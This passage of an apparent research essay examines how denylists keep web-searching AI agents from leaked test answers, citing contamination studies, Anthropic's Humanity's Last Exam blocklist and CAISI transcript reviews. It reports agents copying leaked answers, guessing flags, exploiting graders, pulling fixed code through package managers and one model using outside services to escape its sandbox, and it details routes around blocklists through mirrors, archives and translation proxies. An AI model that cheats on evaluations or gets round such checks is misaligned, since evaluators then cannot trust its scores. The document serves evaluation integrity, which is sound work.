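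GLM-5 scored 45.45 out of 100 without search, 56.10 with search restricted by both the date and content filters, and 72.45 with only the date filter. The other three models showed the same pattern, and removing the content filter raised the four models' scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. Even the smallest increase is larger than the 11.0-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations ranked in the researchers' main test, so a weak filter could easily change which model appears to be the best forecaster.

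Ma and colleagues point out that the increase doesn't measure leakage alone. The content filter removed more than half of the results, including some a forecaster could legitimately have used, such as schedules of upcoming events and speculation about them. Some of the points lost with the filter on were therefore due to overblocking.

The content filter removed nearly all of the leaks. The researchers separately checked 10,000 results from their main test that had passed both filters and found that 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cutoff. An AI model flagged these results, and people confirmed all of them. People also checked a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not flagged and found no leaks.

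In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, search still raised the models' scores by 10.65 to 18.56 points with both filters on, while clean pages didn't help at all in the one by El Lahib and colleagues. The different cutoffs may explain this. Ma and colleagues allowed material up to the day before the recorded outcome, when there is often good evidence of what is about to happen, whereas El Lahib and colleagues stopped on the day the question opened.

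Even the choice and order of results can reveal later events when a search is limited to older pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article about how the Electoral College works. That date became strongly associated with American politics only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

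The order of search results can hint at later information even when none of the pages contain it. Search engines rank old pages with today's software, which reflects what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that this explains their examples, because they can't see how the engines rank pages. If they are right, filtering the text won't help, and they suggest searching with older or simpler ranking software instead. If a denylist removes a page after the search engine has ranked the results, the others stay in the same order. That order could point an agent towards a topic, but it is unlikely to reveal a number such as a melting point.

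### Rebuilding a blocked news article

An agent can also combine fragments from several places. In October 2025, journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tried Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes the results.

Atlas could read some articles that publishers had tried to keep from AI systems. It retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from MIT Technology Review, while ordinary ChatGPT answered that it couldn't because the magazine blocked OpenAI's crawler. To a website, the agent in Atlas looks like a person using Chrome. The magazine's paywall also sends the whole article to the browser and covers it with a pop-up, which hides the text from people but not from the agent.

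Even so, Atlas seemed to avoid the websites of media companies that were suing OpenAI, much as if they were on a denylist. The journalists inferred this from its behaviour and don't describe how OpenAI did it.

The journalists asked Atlas to summarise an article from PCMag, whose parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI that April. Atlas compiled a summary from tweets about the article, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. When they asked for a summary of an article from the New York Times, which was also suing OpenAI, Atlas summarised reporting on the same subject by the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press, three of which had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

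Atlas tried to recover a particular PCMag article, partly from copies of it and partly from what people had written about it. For the New York Times article, it covered the same topic from other sources and may not have recovered anything specific to the article. The PCMag summary may reveal what the publisher wanted to protect, while the other summary doesn't use the New York Times's own reporting. But a block meant to keep the agent from learning about the event itself would have failed in both cases.

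These are single cases, and the journalists don't report how closely the PCMag summary matched the original. Henk van Ess, an expert on online research, had already described in July 2025 how AI agents reconstruct articles from what he called "digital breadcrumbs". Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news* reports that chatbots sometimes guess the missing parts of an article from its headline and earlier coverage. A rebuilt article may therefore include material that wasn't in the original.

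### Identifying articles from publishers that block AI

The Tow Center had published a larger test in March 2025, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search showed the original article in the first three results.

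Overall, the tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Being allowed to read a site didn't guarantee a good answer. None of the publishers blocked Microsoft's Copilot, but it declined more questions than it answered.

Some tools identified articles from excerpts even though the publishers' robots.txt files blocked the tools' crawlers. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten from National Geographic, which blocked it and keeps those articles behind a paywall. The route is clear in at least one case. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of the article on Yahoo News.

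In most of the other cases, it is hard to tell where the answer came from. The researchers suspected that Perplexity had ignored National Geographic's robots.txt file, but noted that Perplexity could also have found references to the articles elsewhere. AI companies can also buy the text. *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies* (Waugh, 2025) reports that some firms collect articles from publishers' sites and supply them to AI companies whose own crawlers the publishers block.

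The tools may not have read the articles. The researchers asked only for the headline, publisher, date and URL, and an ordinary search result usually includes most or all of these. The test therefore shows that a tool can identify an article whose publisher blocks that tool, but not that it can find out what else the article says. The researchers ran each query only once, and they warn that repeating a query could well produce a different answer.

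The Tow Center doesn't appear to have repeated this test in 2026. In January, it published *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), a short follow-up on a different problem. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Two days after the capture, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concluded that AI tools are inconsistent about when they search. A wrong answer in a denylist test therefore doesn't prove that the list worked, because the agent may not have searched.

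### When other outlets have the same news

A larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how far rival coverage can replace a blocked source. The researchers tested six chatbots over 14 days in February. Each day, they took new articles from six regional BBC News services, in six languages, and had an AI model write multiple-choice questions about specific details such as figures, quotations and places. This produced 2,100 questions, each with five options.

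The BBC tries to keep many AI companies from collecting its articles, and several of the chatbots hardly ever cited it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and got 85.0% right. The researchers concluded that the answers were reliably available from other sources.

Those percentages overstate how much the chatbots learned from other outlets. With web search turned off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions about the United States and Canada correctly, because they had background knowledge and could guess among five options. Search improved GPT-5's result on those questions by 31 percentage points, which is a better measure of what it found elsewhere. When the researchers asked questions without options on a separate day in April, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. A chatbot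 may also have read a BBC article without citing it, although the researchers had told the chatbots to cite whatever they consulted.

The chatbots' mistakes show what other coverage can't replace. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and attributed 32.7% to "source divergence", where the chatbot found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English-language shipping reports that put the figure at 10% to 12%. In another 38.8%, the chatbots found nothing relevant enough. This happened mostly with local stories and details about people or organisations that few other outlets had covered.

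A denylist is therefore much better at withholding information that only the blocked page reports than information that is widely known. If nobody else has measured the melting point of the laboratory's compound, and nobody has quoted the answer key, blocking the key and its copies may keep the agent from finding the melting point online. If other chemists have measured it, the agent will probably find a value, but it may differ slightly from the one in the key, such as 141 °C instead of 143 °C.

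## What happened when evaluators put denylists on web-searching agents?

An agent that takes a test with web access may find the test's questions and answers online, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination. This can affect even a test that came out after the model's training ended, unlike the older form of contamination, in which the answers are in the training data. A denylist is the obvious remedy, and evaluators have published enough about their own denylists to give some idea of how well they work.

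### Test answers on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research). They chose Perplexity because its API let them block sites, allow only certain sites and filter by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Blocking Hugging Face would have changed little for them, and they may still have found answers on other sites.

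The researchers gave the Perplexity agents three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 science questions, and the researchers asked each one four times to reduce the effect of chance. They logged every source an agent retrieved and counted an attempt as contaminated if any of them was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

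| Share of attempts contaminated | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

These rates come from a simple check of URLs. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published code matches any address that contains both "huggingface" and "hle". It would miss a copy in a folder named "humanitys-last-exam", and it would count a dataset with "athletes" in its address, because "athletes" contains "hle". The check also doesn't show whether the page contained the answer to the question the agent was working on. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers only a narrow range of sources, so the rate for the web as a whole is probably higher.

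The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face are gated, so visitors must register to open them. The agents found ungated copies that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a marker that test authors add so that AI developers can recognise the test and keep it out of their training data.

The agents used what they found at least some of the time. On one question from Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the one in an uploaded copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

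### What blocking the site changed

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on contaminated questions, whose answers turned up on Hugging Face, than on the others. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly and did about 7 points worse on the rest. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions. These comparisons may be misleading, because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others.

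The researchers therefore put Hugging Face on a denylist and asked the contaminated questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The second run also showed that contamination had helped Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, an effect the first comparison had hidden.

The 15% is a rough estimate, since no agent had more than 86 contaminated questions on any test. It may also underestimate how much the leaked answers helped, because an agent that couldn't open the copy on Hugging Face might have found another elsewhere.

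The effect on total scores was small. Sonar Pro had 84 contaminated questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so a drop of 15 percentage points on those would mean about 13 fewer correct answers out of 2,500, or half a point off its overall score. Han and colleagues argue that this can still matter because a one-point change may alter the ranking of the best models on this test. They cite the narrow gap between OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o4-mini, which was 2.2 points behind. Half a point wouldn't reverse that order, but it could separate two models that were nearly tied.

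### Where the rest of the score came from

Han and colleagues also ran all three tests in full under five search conditions. The table shows how the agents did on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. It leaves out GPQA, where search made little difference.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly lower than the default |
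| Date cutoff | Pages from before the test's release | Lower than the default, but well above the two conditions below |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| No search | Nothing | Well below the date cutoff |

Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the whole web as when it could not search at all, and its score on SimpleQA more than doubled. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of this gain. Han and colleagues infer that much of the useful evidence, and therefore much of the potential contamination, is on other sites, for example in papers, blogs and mirrors.

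The first half of that inference is sound, but the second doesn't follow from the scores. Suppose an agent answers 10 of 100 questions correctly without search, 30 with search, and 29 with search but Hugging Face blocked. The 19 correct answers it still gains through search must come from elsewhere on the web. The scores would be the same whether all 19 came from copies of the test or from the encyclopedias, textbooks and research papers that the agent was supposed to use.

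Honest research is a good explanation for most of the gain on SimpleQA. The test asks for short facts, so an agent that can look them up should do much better than one that can't. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain this way, because its questions are meant to resist a quick internet search. An agent may still find a formula or a specialist paper that helps it work out the answer.

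The date cutoff comes closest to distinguishing leaked test material from legitimate research. Nobody could copy a test before its release, so the researchers limited searches to pages from at least a day before that release. Scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. If the filter worked well, newer pages had been helping the agents, and some of those pages may have contained copies or discussions of the test.

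But the cutoff would also remove legitimate sources. According to the SimpleQA paper, every question can be answered with knowledge from before the end of 2023, so the agents didn't need newer facts, but they may have needed older pages that carried a newer date because someone had since edited them. The filter could also let through pages it should have removed. Perplexity told the researchers that it relies on the dates recorded for each page and may let through pages that have none, and El Lahib and colleagues found similar leaks in other search engines' date filters.

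To measure how much contamination remained, someone would have to read the pages the agents retrieved and separate those derived from the test from those that answered the question independently. Han and colleagues published their logs, so this is possible, and they suggest using browser agents to do it. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that agents copied answers from one site and that blocking the site stopped that route, but weak evidence about how much leaked through other routes.

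Han and colleagues do not think a list of URLs is enough. They recommend combining several filters, searching retrieved pages for the exact wording of test questions, having people and AI models check the logs, and publishing the details of these measures with the scores.

### Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic publishes its denylist for Humanity's Last Exam in system cards, the reports it releases with its models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 27 substring patterns, which applied to both the search and fetch tools. Ten cover whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI, the exam's own website and several sites where students share homework answers. Two are fragments of the exam's name and block any URL that contains them. Six cover two arXiv papers, and the remaining nine each cover a single page, such as a post on X, a Scribd document or a Hacker News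 thread.

Some of the patterns were clearly written to avoid overblocking. The pattern "scale.com" would also match unrelated sites such as grayscale.com. Anthropic instead used "://scale.com" for the main site and ".scale.com" for its subdomains, neither of which matches grayscale.com.

Other patterns are less precise. "hf.co" also matches "hf.com", and "last-exam" matches "last-example", so the software would block a programming tutorial with "last-example" in its URL. The list also blocks all of Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers share technical notes, although presumably only a few of its pages discuss the exam. These errors probably don't hinder the agent much on this exam, because most questions are unrelated to the wrongly blocked pages. They could matter more if someone reused the list for a programming test.

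The list also misses copies. For each of the two papers, Anthropic listed three arXiv addresses: the abstract page, the PDF and the web version. An agent could still open the same paper on a university's server or through Google's translation proxy. The entry for the Hacker News thread has a similar gap. Each comment's address has its own number, so a link to a comment in the thread doesn't match the entry.

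### From 27 entries to 73

Anthropic has printed the same appendix in later system cards, so it is possible to follow how the list changed over seven months.

| Model | Date of the card | Entries | Papers on arXiv | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 27 | Two, with three addresses each | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 43 | Five, by number | One mirror of Hugging Face, six projects on GitHub |
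| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 73 | None | Six more apparent mirrors of Hugging Face, an archive, a translation proxy, a page-reading service, code search |

In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replaced the three addresses per paper with the paper's arXiv number. Each paper then needs only one entry, which blocks any URL containing the number, on any site, including Google's translation of the page and any mirror that keeps the number in its addresses. It doesn't block a copy whose URL omits the number. The list for Fable 5.1 includes a PDF on a Cornell University server whose file name contains the word "arxiv" but no number.

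The GitHub projects show how evaluators themselves can spread a test's questions. One new entry blocks a data folder named after the exam in the code of WebThinker, another team's research agent. Another project has two entries, apparently because its files are available at one address for people and another for programs.

By September, Anthropic was also blocking intermediaries. The list for Fable 5.1 includes seven domains of the archive known as archive.is or archive.today. It also includes the domain from which Google serves translated pages, a service that fetches a page and returns its text in a form convenient for AI models, and a proxy that libraries use to give their members access to journals. Several code search tools are on the list too, because they can show lines from a project that the agent hasn't opened. Blocking these sites also keeps the agent from reaching harmless pages,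 as happened when filtering companies blocked loophole sites.

Some of the other additions would have been hard to predict, such as a section of the shopping site AliExpress and a newsletter's feed, which carries the full articles at a different address from their own pages. An entry doesn't prove that an agent copied an answer from that address, since Anthropic describes the list as covering sources known to discuss the exam. The list may have grown partly because people had written more about the exam by then, and partly because of what newer agents could find.

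By September, the list had also lost all its entries for papers on arXiv, including the one for the paper that introduced the exam, and its entries for particular projects on GitHub's main site. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The fragments of the exam's name were gone too, and a plain "scale.com" had replaced the two carefully written patterns for Scale AI's site.

These changes may mean that Anthropic had switched from matching substrings to matching domains and paths, in which case "scale.com" would no longer block grayscale.com. But the September card prints the list without the matching rule, which anyone trying to reproduce the score would need to know. A substring rule would block the Wayback Machine's copy of the exam's website, while a domain rule would allow it because the Wayback Machine isn't on the list.

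For this exam, Anthropic also limited the fetch tool to URLs that had already appeared in the conversation, the same restriction that helps keep agents from sending data out. It did so after internal tests in which a model that could fetch any address was able to use outside web services to get around the limits of its sandbox. The restriction also supports the denylist. An agent that knows the address of a blocked page can often work out the address of an archived or translated copy, but it can't open the copy unless a search result or another page links to it.

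### Checking transcripts after the test

Anthropic didn't rely on the denylist alone, even for Opus 4.6. After the exam, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read all the transcripts, which record the agent's searches, the results and what the agent wrote. Sonnet 4.5 flagged transcripts in which the agent seemed to have taken an answer from a source that directly discussed the exam. People then checked every flagged transcript, and Anthropic marked the answer wrong in each confirmed case.

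A reviewer can notice a leaked answer wherever it came from, whereas any denylist can only block addresses that somebody has already thought of. Review also leaves the agent free to read legitimate pages on the site where the answer leaked. Each confirmed case gives the evaluator an address to block in the next test.

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved review had found three cases the first one missed, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score on the exam from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three of 2,500 questions are only 0.12 percentage points, about the smallest change that a score published to one decimal place can show. But in all three cases, the answers had got past the denylist on both tools.

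The three answers are only the additional cases from the second review, and Anthropic doesn't give the number from the first, so the denylist may have let through more than three. The reviewers were also looking for sources that directly discussed the exam, so they might not have recognised a page that reprinted a question and its answer without saying where they came from.

Marking contaminated answers wrong removes any benefit from copying, but it is strict, because the agent might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. This would be a reasonable solution for the laboratory with the melting-point question, which wants a fair score and can correct it afterwards. An operator who wants to withhold dangerous knowledge would get no help from it, because the agent has already read the page by the time anyone reads the transcript.

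### Leaks through tools that the agent needs

The US government has searched its own transcripts for the same problem. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published examples of agents that had solved test problems in unintended ways. Some had exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, while others had found information that gave away the solution. CAISI calls the second kind solution contamination, which includes search-time contamination and answers left by mistake in the files an agent receives.

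CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had three AI models review each one, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. The models received a list of known ways to cheat on the test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. They also received the intended solution, which makes it easier to recognise when an agent has copied it. Each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings with an average of at least 5. People confirmed every successful case of cheating.

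Information from the internet leaked into two of the tests. Cybench has 40 problems from past hacking competitions, in which the agent has to break into a system or examine its files to find a secret string, called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, and some agents found these online, some of which included the flag. The software's developers fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified long ago, so an agent can look up the solution in a newer version of the code.

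| Test | What the agents found | Successful cases | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Walkthroughs or flags online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Newer versions of the code | o3: 2 | At least 0.1% |

Hamin and Edelman present the shares as lower bounds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. The shares are also averages across models that behaved very differently. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and both successful cases came from o3, amounting to 0.4% of its attempts. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded in this way. They were among the newest and most capable models CAISI had tested, and GPT-5, the newer of the two, succeeded more often.

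Agents looked for shortcuts more often than the low counts suggest. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the problem, and none guessed correctly. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model, so they don't allow a precise comparison of the models.

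These models and the agents that Han and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Agents in late 2026 are much better at finding things, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to how often they would succeed. Anthropic's three additional cases come from a 2026 model, but that model was working with a denylist.

The agents in CAISI's SWE-bench test had internet access because, to run the code they were fixing, they had to install other software that it depended on. They did this with a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software from a public collection. The collection also contains newer versions of the code with the bug already fixed, so an agent could install the latest version, read its source code and copy the fix. Agents also got newer code directly from GitHub.

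A denylist could have blocked GitHub and any walkthrough whose address CAISI already knew. But blocking the package collection would have prevented agents from installing the software they needed, because the permitted download and the one that reveals the answer come from the same address and differ only in which package or version the agent requests. CAISI has since changed how it gives agents network access in this test.

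The laboratory could have this problem even with a question about chemistry. If its agent needs a chemistry package for its calculations, and the package's latest version includes a table of melting points, the agent can get the answer from an address the laboratory has to leave open.

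## Can a denylist be made complete, and what does an incomplete one still achieve?

Suppose the laboratory leaves the package collection aside and tries to block every web page that carries its answer key. It lists the copies it knows about, then searches for more. When it stops searching, its safety depends on how many copies exist and what share of them it has found.

Let n be the number of copies and c the chance that the denylist covers a given copy. If the list covers or misses each copy independently, it covers all of them with probability cⁿ. The chance that at least one copy stays open is therefore 1 − cⁿ.

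| Copies on the web | Chance of an open copy if c = 90% | If c = 95% | If c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | 52% | 30% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A denylist that has a 95% chance of blocking each copy will very likely leave at least one of 50 copies open. To reduce that risk to 5%, the laboratory would need about a 99.9% chance of blocking each copy.

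An open copy does no harm until the agent finds it. Suppose each search independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular open copy. After k searches, the chance that the agent has found it is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10% for 10 searches and 95% for 300.

We can combine the two formulas. If d is the chance of finding a given open copy, the agent reaches each copy with probability (1 − c) × d, and at least one copy with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − c)d)ⁿ. With 20 copies and 95% coverage, the chance of reaching at least one is 9% for someone who gives up after 10 searches and 62% for an agent that makes 300, so a denylist that usually stops a casual reader can still fail to stop a persistent agent.

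### Where independence fails

Copies are often concentrated on a few hosts, which makes them easier for the operator to block. If all 20 copies were on one site, a single rule would block all or none of them, and the chance of a leak would be 5% instead of 64%. The copies that Han and colleagues counted were all on Hugging Face, so one entry blocked them all.

Gaps in a list can also share a cause. Someone who looks only for English copies will miss every Japanese one, and may still believe the list covers 95% of copies because they counted only the copies they thought to look for. The true risk is then higher than the formula predicts.

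Searches aren't independent either. The search for the paper by Han and colleagues returned seven hosts at once, so one good query can exploit several gaps in the denylist. But 300 versions of the same query may keep returning the same ten pages. The agent gets closer to 300 separate chances if it changes its wording, switches languages and follows links.

The formula also leaves out the operator's ability to look for copies with the same search engine the agent uses. The copies the operator misses will therefore tend to be harder for the agent to find too.

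It is hard to know how much a search for copies has missed. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) illustrates this with a search for websites that the Chinese government blocks. The researchers crawled 71,960 URLs and found 1,490 domains that seemed to be blocked. An earlier project had crawled a million URLs and found 1,255, but only 17 domains were on both lists.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same method gives an estimate of 1,255 × 1,490 ÷ 17, or about 110,000 blocked domains. This is rough, and probably too high if the two projects searched different parts of the web. But the laboratory could use the method on its own list. If two employees search separately and find 20 and 30 copies, with 15 in common, the estimate is 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40 copies. Together they have found 35, so about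 five are missing.

### How long a national denylist gets

China's national filter, the Great Firewall, shows what it takes to maintain a denylist for the whole web. When a user looks up a blocked domain, the filter sends a false answer, which usually arrives before the real one because the filter is closer to the user.

The filter also answers lookups that enter China from abroad, which let Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021) test it from outside in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*. Their system, GFWatch, sent lookups from the United States to two of their own machines in China. Neither machine could answer a lookup, so any answer had to come from the filter. Between April and December 2020 they tested 534 million domains and found 311,000 that the filter blocked. Many were subdomains of the same site, and the researchers traced them to about 138,700 shorter names that triggered the blocking.

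About 41,000 of the blocked domains were unrelated to the sites the censors meant to block. The rule for torproject.org, the website of a tool for anonymous browsing, also blocked mentorproject.org because it matched any name with the same ending. Rules for three short names, 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, caused about 15,000 of these mistakes. Anthropic's entry for "hf.co" has a similar flaw.

The censors had blocked many sites that weren't well known. Only 13.3% of the shorter names appeared in a ranking of about seven million popular domains. The filter blocked most censored domains soon after they entered the test, but two sites about Covid-19, ccpcoronavirus.com and covidhaber.net, entered in April and weren't blocked until July and September. The researchers think China compiles its list partly by hand. A government may be able to tolerate a three-month delay, but in a laboratory test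 lasting a week, the same delay would leave the site unblocked the whole time.

A second system, *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024), tested the filters that inspect web requests after the lookup. It tested 1.02 billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023. Counting each registered domain once, it detected 943,000 that China blocked over unencrypted connections and 55,000 over encrypted ones. China began blocking Hugging Face, among other sites, in 2023.

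By then the censors had corrected much of the overblocking. Nine of the ten worst rules from the earlier study now required a dot before the name, so they matched only the site and its subdomains. A few broad rules remained, including one that blocked any unencrypted site whose name ended in "archive.today".

The filters for lookups, unencrypted requests and encrypted requests used different lists. About 21,800 of the shorter names were on the first two lists but not the third, while only about 7,100 were on all three. A user who gets the correct IP address without the filtered lookup can therefore open many of those 21,800 sites over an encrypted connection. An operator has the same problem if its search tool and its network gateway apply different lists.

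Neither study shows how complete China's list is. The researchers could measure which domains the filter blocked, but not which ones the government would have blocked if it had known about them.

Henan province has its own filter, which blocked 4.2 million domains between December 2023 and March 2025, compared with 741,542 for the national filter, researchers report in Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues found that Henan's filter repeatedly blocked and unblocked whole categories of domains, such as everything ending in .org.uk or .com.au. A rule like that covers sites the censors have never heard of, but most of those sites belong to British charities or Australian businesses that the censors have no interest in.

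### What it costs to block the last copies

Encryption forces a network censor to use broader rules. The Great Firewall can block a single page on an unencrypted connection. Hoang and colleagues explain that an encrypted connection exposes only the domain, so the firewall must block the whole site or allow every page on it.

Blocking by IP address can do more damage, because unrelated sites often share an address. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked certain addresses during matches in LALIGA, the country's top football league, to stop pirate broadcasts. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI, 2026), which measures internet censorship, found that about 554,500 of 9.2 million domains, or roughly 6%, were unreachable at some point during the matches, including the websites of Amnesty International and Greenpeace. During most matches, several networks blocked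 just 4 to 20 addresses.

*First, You Got To Get Mad*, Coinerella's blog post about the findings, reports that about 90% of the affected domains belonged to customers of Cloudflare, which delivers many websites from shared addresses. Cloudflare sponsored part of the research and has a stake in the result, although OONI says it worked independently.

Entries also become harmful with age. Italy's system against pirate broadcasts, Piracy Shield, blocks addresses almost indefinitely. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that hosting companies give old addresses to new customers, whose sites are then blocked for what a previous customer did. In June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains. In an article for RIPE, Europe's registry of internet addresses, Prado reports that the blocks had unintentionally cut off 6,712 domains completely and partly affected another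 402.

The number of legitimate sites a denylist blocks doesn't rise evenly as the list gets longer. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) measured this for Snowflake, a system in which volunteers' computers relay traffic for people in censored countries. It calculated how many relays a censor could block by cutting off entire networks, and how many popular websites would be lost with them.

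The censor could block more than half of the relays by blocking a selected 5% of the networks. It would lose none of the 100 most popular domains and only about 3.5% of the top million. Most of these relays were on home internet connections, which host few websites. Losses rose sharply once the list included large hosting companies. Adding one of Amazon's networks raised the loss among the top 100 domains from 1.37% to 5.48%, and later adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%.

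Copies of a web page are less likely than Snowflake relays to be on home connections. In the GFWeb data, the networks hosting the most blocked sites belonged to Google, Cloudflare, CyberNet Servers and Amazon. A laboratory that blocked by network would therefore begin cutting off large numbers of unrelated sites much sooner than a censor trying to block Snowflake relays.

Blocking by domain or URL removes less useful material, but the loss also grows as the laboratory tries to block copies that are harder to predict. It loses nothing by blocking its own answer key, and very little by blocking a stranger's blog that reprints it. To block a copy whose address it can't predict, it may have to block a whole archive or translation service. If copies keep appearing on GitHub, it can block each one after it appears, or block all of GitHub and lose the software manuals there.

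Removing many pages doesn't always hurt a search tool much. *Octen-WebGR* expected only a slight loss of accuracy from its screening, which removed malware, adult sites and pages with private data. But an evaluator has to block the sites where people discuss the test's subject, and an honest agent would look at those same sites.

### What partial blocking did to piracy

Censors and copyright owners have used incomplete denylists for years, and some of these lists have achieved a good deal. The best evidence comes from Britain, where courts ordered the main internet providers to block piracy sites in three waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared the three waves using records from people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing.

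The blocks didn't remove any films from the internet. Users could still switch to another piracy site, find a mirror or pay for a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round a local block by sending traffic through a server elsewhere. The researchers compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If the blocks changed behaviour, they should have changed it most among the heavy users.

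| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 more | 53 more |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Up at file-sharing sites | Down at sites that store files | Down |
| Use of paid streaming services | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

Blocking only The Pirate Bay, the most popular piracy site in Britain, mostly sent its users elsewhere. Blocking many sites at once led some users to pay for films instead. Danaher and colleagues think this worked because it made pirated films harder to find. Users would have had to look for a new site, learn how to use it and decide whether to trust it.

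The pattern in 2013 supports this explanation. Some of the blocked sites held no films but published links to films stored elsewhere. After the blocks, visits to unblocked storage sites fell too, presumably because people no longer had the links. The researchers saw no such fall at sites where users share files directly, and took this as a sign that people weren't simply afraid of the law. This evidence is weaker, because use of those sites had already been rising among the people most affected by the blocks, which could have hidden a fall.

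The data cover only three months after each wave, so some people may have found new sites later. The researchers' programme receives donations from the American film industry's trade association. They say the association had no control over the work, and they report the failure of the 2012 block as plainly as the success of the later ones.

They also cite an experiment in which moving pirate links down a search engine's results significantly increased legal viewing. The links were still there but less convenient to find.

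### Students who didn't use uncensored access

In China, most people don't try to get past the filter. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested whether this was because they lacked the means. The study followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. Some already used a tool to evade censorship. Among the rest, the researchers randomly chose 963 to receive a free subscription to a fast one, which took less than a minute to set up.

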